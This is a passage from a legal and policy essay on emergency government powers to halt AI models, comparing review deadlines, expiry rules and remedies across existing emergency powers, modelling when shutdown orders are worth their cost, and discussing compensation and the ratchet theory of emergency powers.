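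## Which designs resist use in weaker cases

The table compares these powers on the eight questions. One column gives both the deadline and what happens if no decision is made by then. "Company" means the party bound by the order.

| Power | Trigger | Decision-maker | Who must seek review | Deadline; if missed | Reviewer and standard | Expiry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine stop order | Broken rule and imminent danger | Inspector | Company | 5 days for temporary relief; continues | Department, then a court | 30 days without a public hearing | Mine reopens |
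| Commerce's June 2026 letter | National-security concern; no published test | Commerce Secretary | Company | None; continues | Court, with almost no review of the evidence | None | Service resumes |
| FISA emergency approval | Emergency plus probable cause | Attorney General | Government | 7 days; lapses | Judge makes a fresh finding | 7 days | Limits on using the information |
| Restraining order without notice | Sworn facts showing immediate, irreparable injury | Judge | Government | Earliest possible hearing; lapses at expiry | Government proves its case again | 14 days, renewable once | Bond, but not from the US government |
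| FDA stop order for food | Probable violation and serious harm; company has not acted | FDA | FDA must offer a hearing | 2 days; continues | FDA reviews itself | None | Sales resume |
| FDA food detention | Reason to believe food is adulterated or misbranded | Officer, with a senior official's approval | Owner | 5 days from appeal; ends | FDA reviews itself | 20 to 30 days | Food released |
| Emergency drug suspension | Imminent hazard to public health | Health Secretary | Secretary must offer a hearing | No fixed date; continues | Court asks if the decision was arbitrary | None | Sales resume |
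| National emergency | President's own finding | President | Opponents in Congress | None; continues | Two-thirds of both houses to override a veto | 1 year, renewable without limit | None in the act |
| Order on a foreign purchase (Ralls) | Security risk | CFIUS, then the president | Company | None; continues | Court reviews the procedure only | None | Unclassified evidence and a chance to reply |
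| Military-company listing (Xiaomi) | Ties to the Chinese military | Defense Department | Company | None; continues | Court checks evidence against the statute | None | Listing cancelled |
| Urgent supply-chain designation (Anthropic) | Supply-chain risk and urgent security interest | Agency head | Company | "As soon as practicable"; continues | Agency, then a deferential court | No fixed date | Contracts reopen |
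| Italian privacy order | Violation too urgent for a meeting | Garante's president | Garante | 30 days; lapses | The board, including the president | None once ratified | Service resumes |
| GDPR Article 66 measure | Urgent need to protect rights | National authority | National authority | 2 weeks for a board decision; still expires | Vote of European regulators | 3 months | Service resumes |
| AI Act national measure | Risk, violation and failure to fix | National authority | Other regulators | 3 months; counts as justified | European Commission | None | Measure withdrawn |
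| AI Act Commission measure | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Company | None; continues | EU General Court | None | Decision annulled |
| Grok blocks | Prohibited sexual images | Communications authority | Company | None; continues | Same authority | None | Access restored |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | Company | 5 days; petition fails | Secretary, or D.C. Circuit on the government's record | None | No payment for lost revenue |
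| California proposal | Credible reason to see an imminent threat; company cannot or will not act | State officials | Not specified | Not specified | Court; standard not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Six of the orders in these rows eventually end if nobody reviews them, and none of the six was made under a power written for AI. They are the mine order, the wiretap, the restraining order, the food detention, the Italian privacy order and the Article 66 measure.

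### How a power reaches weaker cases

Legislators can lower the trigger, as Congress did for FDA food detentions. This route at least requires a public vote.

A longer deadline attracts less attention because the conditions for using the emergency power stay the same. An official with a doubtful case for an emergency wiretap can now listen for seven days instead of one.

Routine renewal keeps a power in use after the original danger has faded. In a student note on the National Emergencies Act, Weitzman (2021) argues that Congress undermined the law when it gave up its legislative veto after *Chadha*.

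Officials can also borrow a power from another field, as Commerce did with export controls and the Garante did with privacy law. What triggers the power then has little to do with the danger, so a court can decide whether export law covers a chatbot without considering whether the chatbot is dangerous. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, made a related criticism of Trump's executive order on AI four days before the Fable 5 letter, writing that the order rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

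Finally, officials can get what they want by asking. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 without an order, so none of the protections in the table applied.

### Pressure without an order

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) sets the main constitutional limit on informal pressure. Maria Vullo ran New York's insurance regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through several companies the regulator oversaw, and some of those policies broke state law.

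According to the NRA's complaint, which the justices had to accept as true at that stage, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London on February 27, 2018, 13 days after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She listed technical violations that had nothing to do with the NRA and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later signed settlements with fines totaling $13.3 million.

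The justices unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. An official violates the First Amendment if a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress someone's speech. Courts look at the official's tone and regulatory power, how the recipient reacted, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The insurers had broken the law, but that did not excuse Vullo. She remained free to criticize the NRA and to persuade others to drop it.

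A developer could use part of this reasoning, because after the June order even a polite request from Commerce might sound like a threat. But *Vullo* protects speech, and officials who ask a developer to limit a model because it can break into computers are not obviously punishing anyone's views, even if their evidence is poor. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits *Vullo* better, because Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for what it said in public.

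The NRA also got no money from Vullo despite its victory. In July 2025 the Second Circuit gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on February 23, 2026, almost exactly eight years after the meeting with Lloyd's (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

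A statute could go further by borrowing the *Vullo* test without its requirement about suppressing speech. Officials would have to put any request to restrict a model in writing and state that the developer may refuse. A developer that agreed could still ask a reviewer to treat the request as an order if a reasonable developer would have felt unable to refuse. The government would then have to defend its evidence despite the developer's agreement.

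### When is an order worth its cost?

A simple calculation helps compare the remaining safeguards. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm an order would prevent if it is, and *C* the total losses the order would cause the developer, its customers and everyone else. The order is justified when *pH* is greater than *C*. If *H* is 100 and *C* is 20, officials should act once *p* exceeds 0.2.

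An agency that feels only 5 of the 20 units of loss caused by each action will act whenever *p* is at least 0.05. If it acts on 100 warnings, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, it prevents 1,000 units of harm and causes 2,000 units of loss. It feels only 500 units of that loss, so it sees a gain of 500 from a policy that leaves the country 1,000 worse off.

Now suppose the agency also bears a cost *R* whenever an order proves unfounded, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. It acts when 100*p* is greater than 5 + (1 − *p*)*R*, so its threshold becomes:

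*p* = (5 + *R*) / (100 + *R*)

An *R* of 18.75 restores the threshold of 0.2. *R* has to be larger than the 15 the agency was ignoring because the agency pays it only when it is wrong. At the threshold, the agency is wrong four times in five, so its expected payment is four-fifths of 18.75, or 15.

This assumes that an order prevents all of the harm, that officials estimate *p* honestly, and that someone accurately reviews every order. The last assumption matters most, because many companies never sue:

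| Cost to the agency (*R*) | Share of unfounded orders a reviewer catches | Agency acts from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.05 |
| 18.75 | All | 0.20 |
| 18.75 | Half | 0.13 |
| 18.75 | A quarter | 0.09 |
| 75 | A quarter | 0.20 |
| 100 | All | 0.53 |

The last row shows the danger of setting *R* too high. The agency would ignore a warning with a 50% chance of being right, although acting on it would prevent an expected 50 units of harm and cause 20. Reviewers who wrongly condemn good orders would make the agency even more reluctant to act.

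Penalizing "unfounded" orders would also penalize reasonable ones. If officials act at exactly the right threshold, four out of five of their orders will be false alarms, even though each was reasonable when issued. A fairer rule would impose the penalty only if the evidence was too weak when the official signed. An official acting below the threshold of 0.2 gains at most 15, so any certain penalty above 15 would stop weak orders, and even a much larger one would not discourage strong ones. Reviewers can't measure *p* to a decimal place, though, so officials would probably act only when *p* was some way above the threshold.

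The same arithmetic favors narrow orders. Suppose that disabling one capability prevents 80 of the 100 units of harm but causes 4 units itself. Officials should do it once *p* passes 0.05. A full shutdown prevents only 20 more units and causes another 16, so going that far is justified only if *p* exceeds 0.8.

### Five safeguards compared

Requiring the government to seek review raises the share of orders that are reviewed, which can discourage orders in weaker cases as much as a fourfold increase in the penalty would. It also creates some work for officials with every order, good or bad.

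A bad order does less harm if it lapses when the reviewer is silent. Suppose the harm of 20 builds up evenly over 20 days, while all the danger falls in the first week. An order that lapses after seven days does only 7 units of harm, so the right threshold falls to 0.07, close to the agency's own 0.05. If the danger lasts longer, the reviewer needs the power to extend the order.

Publishing the reasons for an urgent order discourages its use in weaker cases by making review more accurate. Anyone who knew the data could dispute Califano's estimate of phenformin deaths, whereas outsiders had almost nothing to check in the Fable 5 case. Publication also embarrasses an agency that acted on poor evidence, but embarrassment is hard to measure and some officials don't mind it.

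A named decision-maker is probably the weakest of the five safeguards on its own. Lutnick's name was on the June letter, and he suffered no obvious penalty. Naming one official can even encourage weak orders, because that person will also be blamed for a disaster. If fear of blame makes the official count the harm as 150 instead of 100, the threshold is only 0.14 when *R* is 18.75.

Compensation could have the strongest effect, but only if it comes out of the agency's own budget. If the agency had to pay the full 20 after each unfounded order, its threshold would be about 0.21, which is almost exactly right. If the Treasury pays, the threshold stays at 0.05. The U.S. House bill would fine companies that disobey orders but would not make an agency pay for unfounded ones.

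### Who pays for a wrongful shutdown

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A shutdown order leaves the developer in possession of its model weights, which makes a claim for compensation difficult. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines so that miners would move to more essential work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court ruled for a company whose coal mine the government had taken over to avert a strike.

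When the owner keeps the property, courts usually decide whether a restriction is a taking by weighing its economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action. Short orders rarely do enough damage to qualify. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

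Two farming cases show how unpredictable this test is. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), Virginia turkey breeders won compensation after a bird flu quarantine stopped them from selling eggs from a healthy flock. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), an egg producer was denied compensation after officials restricted sales from farms linked to salmonella outbreaks. A developer with a harmless model is more like the turkey breeders, but a court might give great weight to national security and very little to an 18-day interruption.

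Customers have even less chance of compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation. Legion LegalTech would face the same precedent if it sought payment for losing Fable 5. Courts also generally find a taking only when the government's act was authorized, so a company that argues officials had no power to issue the order may undermine its own compensation claim.

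The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, with a large exception for discretionary functions. The exception covers decisions that involve judgment about public policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". In March 1989, after a telephoned threat, the FDA reported cyanide in two Chilean grapes and kept Chilean fruit out of the country for several days. Growers and importers sued, claiming that the laboratory work was careless. In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them because the Commissioner's policy decision had caused their losses.

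The exception doesn't protect officials who ignore a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine to sue, to the extent that officials had approved the vaccine without following required steps. An AI shutdown law with mandatory steps, such as a written warning or an independent test, could therefore make it easier to sue the government when officials skip them. Developers' claims would still have to fall outside the act's other exceptions, including one for interference with contracts.

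Congress can avoid these difficulties by promising payment in the statute, as it does for farmers. Under the Animal Health Protection Act of 2002, the Department of Agriculture pays market value for animals it orders destroyed, unless the owner broke certain rules. The department has paid poultry farmers more than $1 billion since bird flu returned in 2022. Payment encourages farmers to report sick birds early, but it can make them careless, so the department has tied some payments to inspections of farms' disease precautions. The scheme generally doesn't cover sales lost while a barn stands empty, and lost sales would be the main loss in an AI shutdown.

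Under British law, the government pays owners for healthy birds that officials slaughter during a bird flu outbreak, but not for diseased ones. An AI law could likewise require the government to pay a developer only if a reviewer found the danger unfounded and the developer had kept its records and answered the government's warnings. Paying for false alarms would be fair to developers even when officials had acted reasonably.

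The agency's share should be smaller than the developer's loss. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model would lose almost $1 billion in revenue in 18 days, and a bill of that size could stop an agency from ever acting. A Treasury fund could pay the developer, and the agency would repay a capped amount if its evidence had been too weak. The No FEAR Act of 2002 is a precedent. It makes federal agencies reimburse the Treasury for certain discrimination and retaliation payments that used to come from a general fund.

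### Do emergency powers only grow?

Many civil libertarians believe that emergency powers work like a ratchet, with governments gaining authority in each crisis and never giving all of it back. If so, governments would eventually use even a narrow shutdown power in weak cases.

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, doubted the ratchet theory, in which emergency powers rise but don't fall back. They argued that the theory doesn't explain what would let powers rise but keep them from falling, and that it makes implausible assumptions about the people who agree to the changes. They thought long-term changes in technology and population better explained the growth of executive power, and pointed out that individual rights have grown too. They added that a ratchet is not necessarily harmful, since the old arrangement may have been worth replacing.

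Vortex's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025) lists emergency and security laws that governments later dropped, including Britain's Defence of the Realm Act, repealed in 1921, and South Africa's Internal Security Act, repealed in 1991. But Parliament had already passed a permanent Emergency Powers Act in 1920, and the South African law lasted until apartheid was collapsing, so neither case suggests that governments readily give up such powers.

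The legal scholar Mark Tushnet argued that emergencies can change the constraints on decision-makers, according to Posner and Vermeule's (2004) reply to him. An official may have wanted a power for years and get it only because opponents are afraid to object after an attack. Vermeule (2008) accepted that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asked whether they get more than rational legislators would give them. That is the right question, though nobody can observe what rational legislators would have done.

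Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can keep an emergency going unless Congress overrides a veto. This is one mechanism by which emergency powers could ratchet, or outlast the emergencies that justified them, and Posner and Vermeule had said such a mechanism was missing. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had the opposite default. It was set to expire unless Congress renewed it, and it lapsed in June. A ratchet therefore seems to depend on what happens when legislators fail to act, which the drafters of an AI law can choose.

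In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, a statistical study of 850 emergencies, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found that many countries quickly returned to their earlier levels of civil liberty, which contradicts the view that emergencies always reduce liberty permanently. Countries took longer to return where the constitution gave the executive more power. This supports limiting what officials may do under an emergency power.

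Other findings fit the threshold calculation and suggest that leaders respond to how a decision will affect them personally. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World*, found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies when doing so had few political consequences for them. Their earlier study of 79 countries, *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), found that governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike the declarations.

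Strict rules can also fail because governments break them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13 percent) as unlawful, and finds more violations where a second legislative chamber has to approve. A demanding procedure for AI shutdowns might likewise push officials to use a statute written for another purpose or to ask for the shutdown informally by phone.

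*Autocratization by Decree*, a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier draft by Lührmann and Rooney (2019), *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the figure at 59 percent and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Countries already in trouble probably declare more emergencies, so the declarations can't account for the whole difference. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy more through the growth of the security state and populist politics than through emergency powers.

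All of this research concerns powers over whole populations, many of them in autocracies. An order against one company's product is much narrower, and the company has lawyers who can contest it. The findings about broad powers and declarations that are easy to make concern how officials respond to incentives, so they probably apply to such orders better than the estimates of democratic decline do.

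### Will officials hesitate?

The most serious objection to strict review is that officials may hold back when an order is most needed. An official who expects a hostile hearing may wait a day for one more test, and that may be all the time an attacker needs. Strict review might prevent 20 needless shutdowns but allow a single disaster that does far more harm than those shutdowns would have. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* argues more generally that precautions against abuse of power neglect trade-offs and can defeat themselves.

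A fixed penalty has much less influence when the danger is enormous, which is somewhat reassuring. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, while a shutdown still causes 20. Officials should act once *p* exceeds 0.002. With an *R* of 18.75, the agency's threshold is only slightly higher, at about 0.0024. Even with an *R* of 100, it would act on a chance of just over 1 percent.

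But an official can lose a job only once, whether the disaster harms a hundred people or a million, so their personal stake in preventing it doesn't scale in the same way. If that stake is equivalent to only 200 units, an *R* of 100 raises the threshold to 0.35. This is a good reason to charge the agency's budget instead of punishing individuals, and to penalize orders with poor evidence instead of every false alarm. Personal penalties would then be for officials who lied or hid evidence.

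Officials also seem to tolerate strict review better when they can act first. After September 2001, attorneys general approved far more emergency surveillance, although a judge soon had to examine each case. The FDA has to do much more before it can order a recall, and it rarely orders one. The comparison is imperfect, because wiretaps are secret and a mistaken one causes little public embarrassment.

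An AI law could therefore require only three things when the government issues an urgent order: a senior official's signature, a short statement of the threat, and a reason why a narrower measure won't work. The government would then have a week to bring its full evidence to an independent reviewer. Officials with a good reason to act would lose nothing by explaining it a week later. A developer with a safe model could still lose a week of sales, which a compensation scheme could cover.
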